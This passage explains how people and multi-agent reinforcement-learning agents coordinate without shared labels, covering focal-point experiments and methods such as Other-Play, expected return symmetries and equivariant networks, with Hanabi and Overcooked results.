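The Amsterdam players accepted 9 instead of 10 to use a unique option. Faillo and colleagues explored the limits of this behaviour with 18 games in which players chose among three circles of the same colour. As in the unlabelled games described earlier, two circles offered mirror-image payments and the third offered a different pair. Both players saw the circles in the same positions, but the researchers expected the positions to be too unremarkable to help them coordinate.

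In one game, two circles paid both players €10 and the third paid both €9. Players who choose at random between the €10 circles match half the time and earn €5 on average, while two players who choose the third circle earn €9 for certain. A label that distinguished the €10 circles could make them the better choice, but only if it were very clear. Suppose each player chooses the €10 circle that stands out more to them, and that this is the left-hand one with probability q. They then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². To average at least €9, they must match at least 90% of the time, which requires q to be about 0.95. Even if four players in five agreed about which circle stood out, a pair would match only 68% of the time and would do better by choosing the €9 circle.

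Players did not always reason this way. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the best option for the pair if it split the money more equally than the alternatives. They were less likely to choose it if both players would have earned more by matching on either of the alternatives. The choice that follows from equal treatment is least obvious in that situation, because the players have to give up two better outcomes that they have no way to choose between.

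Earlier pie games by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich show how much the division of the money matters. In each game, one slice had a different colour from the other two, and team reasoning recommended choosing it. Faillo and colleagues report how many players did so:

| Payments on the two matching-colour slices | Payments on the odd slice | Share choosing the odd slice |
|---|---|---|
| $6 and $5, or $5 and $6 | $5 and $5 | 90% |
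| $10 and $5, or $5 and $10 | $5 and $5 | 83% |
| $6 and $5, or $5 and $6 | $7 and $5 | 29% |
| $6 and $7, or $7 and $6 | $7 and $5 | 7% |

In the first two games, nearly everyone chose the odd slice, although each player could have earned more from one of the others. It was the only slice of its colour and the only one that paid both players the same. In the last two games, it kept its unique colour but paid one player more than the other, and most people chose a different slice.

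Equal payments can be enough to draw people to an option, even without a distinctive colour. Faillo and colleagues describe experiments by Bett and others in which one option paid the players 6 and 7, another paid them 7 and 6, and a third paid both the same. Everyone chose the third option when it paid 6.5 or 6 each. When it paid 5 each, less than either player would have received from the other two, 78% still chose it.

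These choices match the advice of equal treatment, but the players may have made them for other reasons. An equal split is familiar and seems fair, so people could choose it without considering that the other two options are mirror images. Van Elten and Penczynski (2015) had players send one another written recommendations, which give some insight into their reasoning. According to Faillo and colleagues, very few messages mentioned the difficulty of coordinating on one of two equivalent options. People can therefore behave as if they had worked out the symmetries of a game without explicitly doing so. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both team reasoning and level-k reasoning, and that the payments influence which one they use.

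### What catches the eye

When the options are places in a picture, people may agree simply because they look at the same things first. Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, tested this with an algorithm called the Salience Attentive Model. Its developers had trained it on eye-tracking data to predict where people look in the first few seconds of viewing an image. It responds to features such as colour and contrast and to objects such as faces and text, and it has no information about the game. When players tried to choose the same location in an image, the correlation between predicted salience and matching success was 0.57.

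Visual salience also influences people when it would be better to ignore it. In a hide-and-seek version, seekers would have found hiders 7% of the time if everyone had chosen at random. According to a summary by IGIER, a research institute at Bocconi University in Milan, they found them 9% of the time because both sides tended to pick visually salient places. In the games with boxes, by contrast, hiders tended to avoid the odd one out. Something that catches the eye appears to affect people more automatically than something they have to identify as unique.

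Li and Camerer also used Schelling's parachutist puzzle, with a version of the map that showed several houses, roads, a pond, a river with one bridge, and two places marked x and y. Seven of the eight people Schelling asked chose the bridge. When 61 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, could earn $1 by matching, 59% chose the bridge and 25% chose the x. The algorithm rated the bridge and a fork in the road at the upper left as the two most salient areas. It did not pick out the x, because nothing in its training had linked an x on a map with buried treasure.

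In an online version, participants saw a written list of the map's ten most prominent places instead of the map. Only 5% chose the bridge, while 49% chose "x on the map" and 14% chose the small house near the pond. Li and Camerer conclude that the bridge's popularity depends on how it looks. But the list also removed the layout of the roads and river, so participants couldn't see how central the bridge was.

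Uniqueness alone does not explain either result. The map has only one bridge, but also only one pond and one x, so a player looking for a unique feature would find several. Every place on the list has its own description, so someone who ignored what the descriptions mean would have to choose at random and would match one time in ten. Half the participants chose the x, so two participants drawn at random would match at least a quarter of the time.

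## How does Other-Play stop agents from breaking ties arbitrarily?

Agents trained by self-play also develop preferences among equivalent options, but by accident. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid colliding by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play robots learn to swerve to one side, but which side varies randomly between training runs, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

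A small game in Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, has payoffs that fit this example. With the robots' options filled in, the shared rewards are:

| | Partner swerves left | Partner swerves right | Partner slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Swerve right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

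Swerving left earns more than slowing down when the partner swerves left more than three times as often as right. Once two copies of an agent pass that ratio by chance, they settle on swerving left, as they settled on one of the ten identical levers, and earn 2 every time. They could just as easily have learned to swerve right. In a large population of such agents, half the pairs earn 2 and half earn −2, for an average of 0, whereas agents that always slowed down would earn 1 with any partner.

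The same thing happens in Hanabi, where Bard and colleagues found that training runs with similar final scores can produce very different conventions. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports that 30 self-play runs on a toy version of the game settled on incompatible conventions after starting from different random points.

### When is a relabelling a symmetry?

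Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes away the reward for agreeing by luck. It starts from a list of the task's symmetries. In a Dec-POMDP, a relabelling φ renames the states, the actions and the observations, so that each old name corresponds to exactly one new name. It is a symmetry if three conditions hold for every state s, next state s′, combination of actions a and observation o:

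- Transitions: P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a). The renamed actions lead from the renamed state to the renamed next state with the same probability as before.
- Rewards: R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s). The renamed step earns the same reward.
- Observations: O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i). Each agent i receives the renamed observation with the same probability.

Forkel and colleagues add that the renamed starting states must be as likely as the original ones.

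Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in the middle of a room and can move up, down, left or right. Flipping the room top to bottom is a symmetry, provided that "up" and "down" also swap. If the goal were near the top wall, the flip would not be a symmetry, because it would move the goal, and therefore the reward, near the bottom wall.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π is a policy and τ is everything an agent has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes action a after history τ. In the collision game, the only symmetry, apart from the one that changes nothing, swaps left and right. It turns "always swerve left" into "always swerve right" and leaves "always slow down" unchanged.

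### The objective and why it works

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected total reward when one agent follows policy π₁ and its partner follows π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over all φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where Φ is the set of symmetries, each with equal weight. An agent therefore has to do well with a partner that plays the same kind of strategy but may have broken the ties differently. In the collision game, "always swerve left" earns 2 with its unchanged partner and −2 with the relabelled one, so its Other-Play value is 0. "Always slow down" has a value of 1 and wins.

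Hu and colleagues show that this value equals the expected reward when both players independently draw a random relabelling and play the result. The proof has two steps:

1. Relabelling both players' policies with the same symmetry doesn't change their reward, since the task is the same under the new names. So J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ(π₂))) for any symmetry φ₁, and one can average the right-hand side over all choices of φ₁.
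2. Applying φ and then φ₁ is itself a symmetry. As φ runs through the whole set, the combination also runs through the whole set and reaches each member exactly once. One can therefore replace the combination with a single symmetry φ₂, drawn independently of φ₁.

The Other-Play objective is the average of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) over independent draws of φ₁ and φ₂. In the collision game, two robots that always swerve left therefore get the same score as two robots that each toss a coin between left and right.

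This matters because two designers with no shared labels are unavoidably in the coin-tossers' position. Treutlein and colleagues make the assumption precise by imagining that each designer trains an agent on a copy of the task with randomly shuffled names, and that the two agents then play together in the original task. A rule such as "pull the lever listed first" would lead them to different levers, much as the two consultants' labels led their clients to different objects. Whatever rule a designer uses, its result in the original task is an even mixture of relabelled policies. The designers therefore do best by choosing the policies whose mixtures earn the most together, which are the ones that maximise the Other-Play value.

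Neither designer then has a reason to switch to another method. Both receive the same reward, so a switch that raised it would create a pair of policies with a higher Other-Play value than the highest possible, which is impossible. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between training methods rather than moves in the game, and conclude that it is the best one available. Their proof assumes that there is only one best solution, but Treutlein and colleagues found tasks with several that are incompatible with each other.

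### The lever game

The standard example is a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the tenth, because its reward is different.

If each player picks at random among the nine levers worth 1, they match one time in nine and earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Other-Play therefore selects the tenth lever, the only one that a successful self-play run would never choose. Across 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents coordinated on it with their training partners and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

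The game has the same structure as one that Bardsley and colleagues gave to people, with four 10s and a 9. Most players in Amsterdam coordinated by choosing the 9. Faillo and colleagues found that people are less likely to choose the unique option when both alternatives pay more. Other-Play, however, would select the unique lever at any reward above 1/9, so it would choose a certain 0.12 over a possible 1.

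Level-k reasoning leads away from the tenth lever, just as it led away from the 9. Hu and colleagues hoped that level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies would reduce arbitrary tie-breaking in Hanabi, and they also tried training a population of agents. None of these approaches gave high cross-play scores. For reasoning levels one to five, their reported averages ranged from 0.95 to 2.48 points out of 25. In hindsight, this did not surprise them, since the same approaches would fail in the lever game.

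Other-Play does not help when no option is unique. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that in a game where two agents must pick the same card from five equivalent ones, Other-Play agents matched at the chance rate, even with their own training partners. Self-play agents always matched with their training partners but matched with others at the chance rate.

### What if one lever is red?

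Suppose someone paints one of the nine levers red, and both players can see it. The paint doesn't change a description that lists only levers and rewards, so an Other-Play agent still pulls the tenth lever. Two people could do better by both pulling the red one, which would earn them 1.

Many people would probably pull the red lever. In the experiment with rows of eight boxes, players who wanted to match chose the odd one out about 90% of the time when the other seven boxes were identical. The red lever might attract fewer people than that, because the tenth lever also stands out by paying a different amount, and those rows had no such second option. If a partner pulls the red lever with probability r and the tenth lever otherwise, pulling red earns r on average and pulling the tenth earns 0.9(1 − r), so red is the better choice once r is above 9/19, or about 47%. With a partner who pulls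 red 90% of the time, an Other-Play agent, which pulls the tenth lever, would average only 0.09, a tenth of what it earns with another Other-Play agent.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof applies to players with no shared labels, and two people who both see the red lever and can name it share a label.

### The training loop

Averaging over every symmetry would be slow in a large task, so in practice the program samples them. It adds the following steps to ordinary self-play:

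1. At the start of each episode, draw a random symmetry for each agent, independently of the other agent's.
2. Translate everything an agent observes into that agent's labels before passing it on.
3. Translate the action the agent chooses back into the original labels and carry it out.
4. Update the policy from the shared reward in the usual way.

The translation stays the same for the whole episode, so each agent sees a consistent world. The program relabels both agents, while the formula relabels only the partner, but the proof shows that the two are equivalent. Other-Play doesn't change the learning rule, so a designer can add it to almost any self-play method, but has to supply the list of symmetries.

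In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used all 120 permutations of the five colours, including the one that leaves every colour unchanged. Ranks are not interchangeable, because the rules treat them differently.

Under Other-Play, agents earn little from a code in which a red hint means "play your newest card". The colours are renamed separately for each agent, so a hint that one agent sees as red may be green in the original labels and white to its partner. The partner sees it as red in only one episode in five on average. The hint still conveys its ordinary information, because the cards, hints and stacks are renamed together. A player who learns that two of her cards are white can still compare them with the white stack.

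Researchers also use Other-Play to keep simulations realistic. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), some simulated people earn a reward for conforming, which they could maximise by all making the same first guess before receiving any information from their neighbours. Training with Other-Play is meant to prevent this.

### The 2020 results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They also tested it on a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Training both versions with and without Other-Play gave four methods. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each design. Every pairing played 10,000 two-player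 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered the self-play score, so agents evidently do not need colour codes to play Hanabi well. Yet the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped even more on its own. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards, which leaves less room for private codes. Combining the two worked best, so their benefits overlap only in part.

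Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly under SAD with Other-Play, but agents with larger, more complex networks developed different strategies and scored lower.

To find the conventions behind these scores, Hu and colleagues recorded how agents responded to each hint. One plain SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play the second card". Other-Play eliminated such codes. Its agents used colour hints mainly to tell a partner to save a card or to narrow down the meaning of a later rank hint. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand. In a small test, people scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent.

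Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours does not change this convention, because it treats all five alike. The agent's training partner understood it, but a partner from another run had no way to guess it. The agent was the worst partner for the best of the Other-Play agents trained without the auxiliary task. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play may reflect a flaw in the objective, which can have several incompatible solutions, rather than a failure to optimise it.

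### Later tests

Newer benchmarks have been harder for Other-Play. Chirra and colleagues report results for six Overcooked V2 kitchens. Other-Play beat self-play in cross-play in all six, but its averages ranged only from −11 to 62, while policies that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as code averaged between 130 and 218. In the easiest version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.8, while policies by GPT-6 Astra reached 7.3. Other-Play scored zero in a version where players must remember the cards.

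One Overcooked result shows how much Other-Play depends on its list of symmetries. In the first kitchen, agents trained with Other-Play averaged 47 in cross-play when the program relabelled the ingredients and showed each agent its surroundings on a fixed map of the kitchen. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports an average of 117 with the same relabelling but a view centred on the agent. The fixed map let agents form conventions about particular places, which relabelling the ingredients did not disrupt.

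## Which differences between options count as arbitrary?

The differences an Other-Play agent can use depend on how the designer describes the game. The agent ignores that a lever is red only because the designer left colour out of the description. If the description included colour, and the designer required symmetries to preserve it, swapping a red lever with a grey one would no longer be a symmetry.

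Suppose four levers pay the same, and two are grey, one is red and one is blue. A designer could describe them in at least three ways:

| What the description records | Levers that remain interchangeable | Best possible matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rewards | All four | 25% |
| Which levers share a colour, but not the colours' names | The two grey levers with each other, and red with blue | 50% |
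| The name of each colour | The two grey levers | 100% |

In the middle row, players can tell the labels apart but have no shared ranking of them, which Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call an unfamiliar frame. Players can then identify a label only by how often it appears, and red and blue each appear once.

The matching rates in the table also assume that both players follow the same rule. In the middle row, "pull a lever whose colour appears twice" and "pull a lever whose colour appears once" both give a matching rate of 50%, but players who follow different rules never match. If each player picks a rule by tossing a coin, they match a quarter of the time, the same rate as if they had ignored the colours. In the bottom row, the players still have to agree on red or blue.

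Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics prove that this pattern is general. Adding detail to a description never rules out advice that already satisfied their axioms, and it may allow new advice. Detail can raise the score players could achieve, but it also gives them more ways to disagree. To choose among the acceptable pieces of advice, players need a further shared rule, or meta-norm, such as "prefer the higher payoff" or "red comes before blue". Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics also show that every set of symmetries a game allows corresponds to some way of labelling its options, so choosing the labels amounts to choosing the symmetries.

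The way a description combines labels matters too. In another of their examples, restated here with cards, the five cards show a red circle, a blue circle, a red square, a blue square and a green triangle. A player who treats shape and colour separately can use either one to pick out the triangle, because no other card shares its shape or its colour. But if the description gives each card a single combined label, such as "red circle", every label appears exactly once. If those labels are also unfamiliar, all five cards become interchangeable.

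Tiny differences in payoff can have large effects. If one lever pays 0.999 and nine pay 1, agents can coordinate on the 0.999 lever just as they can on the 0.9 lever in the standard lever game. A designer who rounds rewards to two decimal places removes the only difference that lets them do this. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics argue that people are also sensitive to such differences. They find that their theory fits most results from the experiments in which a ten-cent difference pushed people's matching rate below 50%.

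### Solutions that do not depend on names

Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection requires that if the options are renamed, the solution stays the same except for the names. This is why the two diners have to randomise. Swapping the names Luigi's and Fabio's leaves the game unchanged, so it must also leave the recommendation unchanged. A recommendation that each diner choose Luigi's with probability p becomes, after the swap, a recommendation to choose it with probability 1 − p, and the two are the same only if p is one half.

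It can be hard to tell whether two options are interchangeable. In this game from Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, both players receive the amount shown:

| | Partner plays L | Partner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Play T | 6 | 7 |
| Play M | 10 | 0 |
| Play B | 0 | 10 |

M and B differ, even though each pays 10 against one of the partner's options and 0 against the other. Swapping M and B leaves these payoffs unchanged only if L and R are swapped too, but swapping L and R changes the payoffs for T, which pays 6 with L and 7 with R. Two players could use this difference to agree on M and L, or on B and R, even if neither of them ever plays T.

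Checking options two at a time can miss such differences. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics construct a larger game in which each player's six options seem to fall into two groups of three equivalent ones. Players who randomise within the best groups earn 1 on average. But no relabelling of the whole game supports these groups. Checking the whole game reveals one pair of options that both players can identify and that gives each of them 4. Other-Play relabels the whole task at once, so it would avoid this mistake if its list of symmetries were correct.

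### Breaking symmetry by chance

Players who meet repeatedly can create differences that the original description lacks. In the games that Haller and Crawford analysed, players without a common language for their options first have to break the symmetry by chance. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe the strategy for three options:

1. In the first round, pick each option with equal probability.
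2. If the choices match, repeat them.
3. If they do not match, switch to the option that neither player picked.

The players match one time in three in the first round and every time in the second. Over two rounds they average 4/3 matches, twice as many as if they picked at random both times.

With only two options they do slightly worse. They match half the time in the first round, and if they match, they can repeat their choices in the second. After a mismatch there is no unused option for both to choose, so they have to randomise again. They therefore match three-quarters of the time in the second round, for an average of 5/4 matches overall.

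With two options, players who have matched can keep matching either by both repeating their choice or by both switching every round. Haller and Crawford mention both possibilities. Goyal and Janssen object that a player who repeats will not match a partner who switches, and that rationality alone gives neither player a reason to prefer one plan. They report that in the infinitely repeated game, the best strategy is unique for three options, and for five if players care little about later rounds. For any other number, players need an additional convention to choose among the best strategies.

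Most people would probably find it natural to repeat a successful choice, but even repeating requires a shared description of the options. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show this. One player calls the options "top" and "bottom". The other uses the word "tottom" for the top option through a certain round and for the bottom option afterwards. If they match in that round and each sticks to their own word, they fail to match in the next, and each could accuse the other of changing. Nobody talks like this, but a robot could easily act this way. If it records levers as "left" and "right" from its own point of view and then moves to the other side, repeating "left" means pulling a different lever.

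Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need to share some convention before they can learn another. *Breaking the Symmetry* finds that when two players must end up making different choices, a slight conflict of interest can help. When the players' interests coincide, many conventions are equally good, but a small conflict often leaves a single best one, which treats both players equally. In the one-off games described earlier, by contrast, unequal payments usually made it harder for people to match.

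*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) studies how quickly players can match when they start with options they cannot tell apart. It classifies the optimal strategies for both the worst-case and the average number of rounds.

A theory can also treat so many things as symmetric that players can't learn from earlier rounds. Treutlein and colleagues apply Harsanyi and Selten's approach to a two-round game with ten levers. The approach splits each player into separate decision-makers, one for each possible history, and lets the levers be renamed between rounds. "The lever we both pulled" then has no fixed meaning, so the players choose at random in both rounds and average 0.2 matches per game. Other-Play keeps the same names throughout an episode, so its agents can repeat a successful choice or, if the first round failed, choose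 between the two levers they pulled. They average 0.65 matches.

### When Other-Play has several best answers

Using the same names throughout an episode creates a different problem when there are only two levers. In Treutlein and colleagues' two-stage lever game, two agents each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and pull again. They earn 1 for each match and lose 1 for each mismatch. After a match, one policy repeats the first choice and the other switches levers. Both randomise in the first round and after a mismatch. "Repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing whatever the levers are called, so Other-Play cannot rule either out.

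Each policy earns 0.5 on average with a partner that follows the same policy. A repeating agent and a switching agent fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, and they average −0.5. If half of all training runs produce each policy, the average in cross-play is 0, the same as for agents that pull levers at random.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm whose agents score highest together when designers train them separately on copies of the task with shuffled names. Other-Play can be suboptimal here because it finds policies that could achieve the highest score but does not ensure that all designers pick compatible ones.

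Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a number that does not depend on names. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play and keeps the one with the highest number. If the function measures how strongly an agent's actions are correlated, for example, designers would keep "repeat". Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no designer would gain by abandoning it if the others use it.

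Their practical version scores each policy with an arbitrary function. The function rewrites each game history to keep only the pattern of repetitions, so "lever 1, then lever 1" becomes identical to "lever 2, then lever 2". A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each history into a number, and the policy's score is the average over many games. When each designer chose among 32 policies, their agents came close to the best possible cross-play score.

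Treutlein and colleagues do not consider this a satisfactory solution. Designers who agree on the random weights of a network have made the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to exclude, and they could almost as easily have agreed on a lever. A preference for simple policies would be easier to defend and could also select "repeat", but the designers would need to share an idea of what is simple.

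Sometimes the best policy under Other-Play is arbitrary. In a variation of the game, one agent has an extra task in a third round, which doesn't affect the first two rounds. The extra task makes the agents distinguishable, so they can use a rule for which one changes levers after a mismatch. If both follow the same rule, they are guaranteed to match in the second round, but "the agent with the extra task changes" and "the other agent changes" are equally good rules. If the agents follow different rules, both change or both stay, and they fail again. Treutlein and colleagues think both agents should randomise instead. No optimal solution to the label-free problem does this, because randomising scores lower than having both agents follow the same rule.

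They propose letting designers agree on general ideas for an algorithm but not on details such as code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague, and they leave open whether "repeat what worked" counts as a general idea. With human partners, a designer can settle that question by observing what people do.

### Symmetries that preserve the score

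In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) enlarge the set of symmetries so that Other-Play makes an agent compatible with a wider range of partners. Their symmetries have to turn good policies into other good policies, but don't have to preserve the rules of the task.

The definition starts with policies that usually choose the best action but sometimes try others. Let Q(τ, a) be the total future reward an agent expects if it takes action a after history τ. The policy chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(τ, a)/α), where a larger α means more exploration. Let Π* be the set of policies of this kind with the highest self-play score. A relabelling φ of actions and observations is an expected return symmetry if

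φ(π) belongs to Π* for every π in Π*.

Exploration is needed because a policy that always takes the best action never reaches some situations. A relabelling could scramble the policy's behaviour there and still count as a symmetry, since the score wouldn't change. Every ordinary symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is also an expected return symmetry, because it leaves the score of every policy unchanged.

Muglich and colleagues propose two criteria for a good set of symmetries:

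- **Diversity:** the relabelled versions of a policy should cover the range of partners that an agent might meet.
- **Optimality:** the relabelled versions should play well, since there is no reason to prepare for partners that no sensible designer would produce.

If the only symmetry is the one that changes nothing, Other-Play reduces to self-play, which satisfies optimality but offers no diversity. If the symmetries can turn any policy into any other, the agent learns to play with a random partner, and most of the policies that partner could have are terrible.

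A toy game shows how the new definition differs from the old one. Two players each choose 0 or 1. They receive a reward of 1 immediately if both choose 0, or one step later, by a different route, if both choose 1. Swapping the actions is not a symmetry of the Dec-POMDP, because it changes when the reward arrives and what happens in between. But later rewards are not discounted, so the total reward is the same. As long as the policies do not explore too much, the swap turns the best policy that favours 0 into the best policy that favours 1, and vice versa, so it is an expected return symmetry.

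A program can learn such symmetries without knowing the rules of the task. For Hanabi, each simulated designer followed these steps:

1. Train six policies by self-play from different random starting points, then freeze them.
2. Choose a pair of actions to swap.
3. Train a neural network to translate the observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the swap. Extra terms in the objective encourage translations that undo themselves when applied twice and that still work when combined with others.
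4. Repeat this for 64 randomly chosen pairs of actions, and keep the 11 symmetries that best preserve the score.
5. Train new policies with Other-Play on the learned symmetries.

The third step takes a lot of computation, since each search used 2.25 billion steps of simulated play. But with this method the designer doesn't have to list the symmetries by hand, which matters because finding them exactly can be computationally infeasible in a large Dec-POMDP.

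Muglich and colleagues compared five agents trained in this way with two other groups of five:

| Training method in Hanabi | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned symmetries raised the mean cross-play score by 13 points compared with the colour permutations, with almost no drop in the self-play score. This suggests that most of the remaining incompatibility came from conventions unrelated to colour names, such as the earlier Other-Play agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

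The learned symmetries also came close to satisfying the optimality criterion in Hanabi. The new policies averaged 23.59 with relabelled versions of themselves. When Muglich and colleagues relabelled the policies first and repeated the test, the average was 23.34.

The results in Overcooked V2 are much weaker. In the one kitchen Muglich and colleagues tested, mean cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. They emphasise that the gap between the two scores shrank, but more than nine-tenths of that change came from agents playing worse with their own training partners. One possible reason for the weaker results is that the program learned these symmetries differently. It looked for translations that made pairs of separately trained policies play well together, which assumes that some of those policies are equivalent.

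The method also fails in the two-stage lever game. No relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch", so the two policies remain incompatible. With three levers, switching after a match is no longer a competing alternative to repeating, because there are two levers to switch to. In that version, each of the five agents learned exactly the six permutations of the levers.

### What a wider set of symmetries can erase

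The toy game also shows a drawback of enlarging the set of symmetries. Two people who understood the game could probably agree to take the immediate reward. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's axioms would allow this too, because the timing makes the options different. An agent trained with the wider set has to treat the options as equivalent, so on average it would match only half the time.

The loss grows with the number of options. Suppose there are four, and matching on any of them earns a reward of 1, but the reward for the fourth arrives a step later. Ordinary symmetries can exchange only the first three, so Other-Play selects the fourth and its agents match every time. But all 24 permutations of the four options are expected return symmetries, because the total reward is the same whichever option the agents match on. With this wider set of symmetries, Other-Play's agents match at best one time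 in four.

When people choosing among four boxes wanted to match, they picked the odd one out 79% of the time. If they treated the fourth option's different timing like a difference in appearance, an agent that always chose that option would match them about as often, while an agent that chose evenly among all four would match them 25% of the time. Since every match earns the same reward, a test of total reward alone cannot show which differences people would use.

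In Hanabi, the wider set of symmetries removed mostly distinctions that separately trained agents used in incompatible ways, so removing them helped the agents coordinate. Human players may still rely on some of these distinctions, such as the order in which a player drew her cards. Muglich and colleagues' cross-play tests paired agents only with other agents, so a higher score shows that the agents stopped relying on conventions their partners did not share, but not whether they also gave up conventions that people would have understood.

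## Can symmetry be built into the network or the training objective?

Other-Play relabels the game at random during training, and the agent has to learn that the labels don't matter. Two other methods aim for a policy that doesn't change when the game is relabelled. One averages a network's outputs over relabelled versions of its input. The other makes agents act so randomly during training that they stop settling on arbitrary conventions.

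### Permuting the inputs and the outputs

A policy is permutation-equivariant if rearranging its inputs always rearranges its outputs in the same way. Suppose an agent sees a number on each of three levers and gives each lever a score. For the numbers 4, 1 and 1, the scores are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the 4 moves to the middle lever, an agent with an equivariant policy gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An agent with a bias towards the first lever might instead give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

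An equivariant agent cannot break ties arbitrarily. If all three levers show a 1, swapping two of them doesn't change the input, so it cannot change the scores, and all three must be equal. In general, a policy π is equivariant if every symmetry φ satisfies

π(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

for every action a and history τ. Choosing every action at random also meets this condition, so equivariance alone does not make an agent any good.

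Some networks are equivariant by design, for example because they apply the same attention calculation to each action's features. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make an ordinary network equivariant.

### Averaging over relabelled inputs

Their method runs the network once for each symmetry g in a set G, translates each output back into the original labels, and takes the average:

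S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹(ψ(g(x)))

Here ψ is the original network, x is its input and |G| is the number of symmetries. Suppose the network scores three identical levers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and G contains the three rotations of the levers. Rotating identical levers doesn't change the input, so the network gives the same scores each time. Undoing each rotation turns these scores into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which average to one-third for each lever.

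The set G must be a group, meaning that combining two of its symmetries, or reversing one, gives another member of the set. As in the proof for Other-Play, relabelling the input then only reorders the symmetries being averaged over, so the averaged output is relabelled in the same way. Muglich and colleagues also prove that averaging leaves an already equivariant network unchanged, so the method can produce any equivariant policy the original architecture can represent.

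Hanabi agents use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one turn to the next. Each relabelled input produces its own updated memory, and Muglich and colleagues average these too. Averaging is not an obvious choice here, because the memory is computed non-linearly, but it scored slightly higher than keeping only the memory from the original input. The averaged memory is the same for a history and its relabelled versions, so it cannot record which of several interchangeable colours appeared earlier. The agent has to get that information from its current observation.

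A designer can average over the symmetries during training or after it. Averaging afterwards needs no further training and works with agents trained by almost any method, but the network has to process one input per symmetry at every move. Computers can process these inputs in parallel, but the number of symmetries grows quickly with the number of colours, from 120 for Hanabi's five to more than 3.6 million for ten.

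Muglich and colleagues therefore used smaller groups. Arranging the five colours in a circle gives five rotations, or ten symmetries if flips are included. Any colour can take any other's place, so an agent cannot give red a special meaning. It can still treat neighbouring colours differently from colours further apart.

### What averaging achieved in Hanabi

The clearest test compared the same trained agents before and after averaging. Some agents were trained with the Simplified Action Decoder or Other-Play. Others were trained with independent Q-learning, in which each player separately learns the value of its actions, or off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed base policy had made them. Each pairing played 5,000 games.

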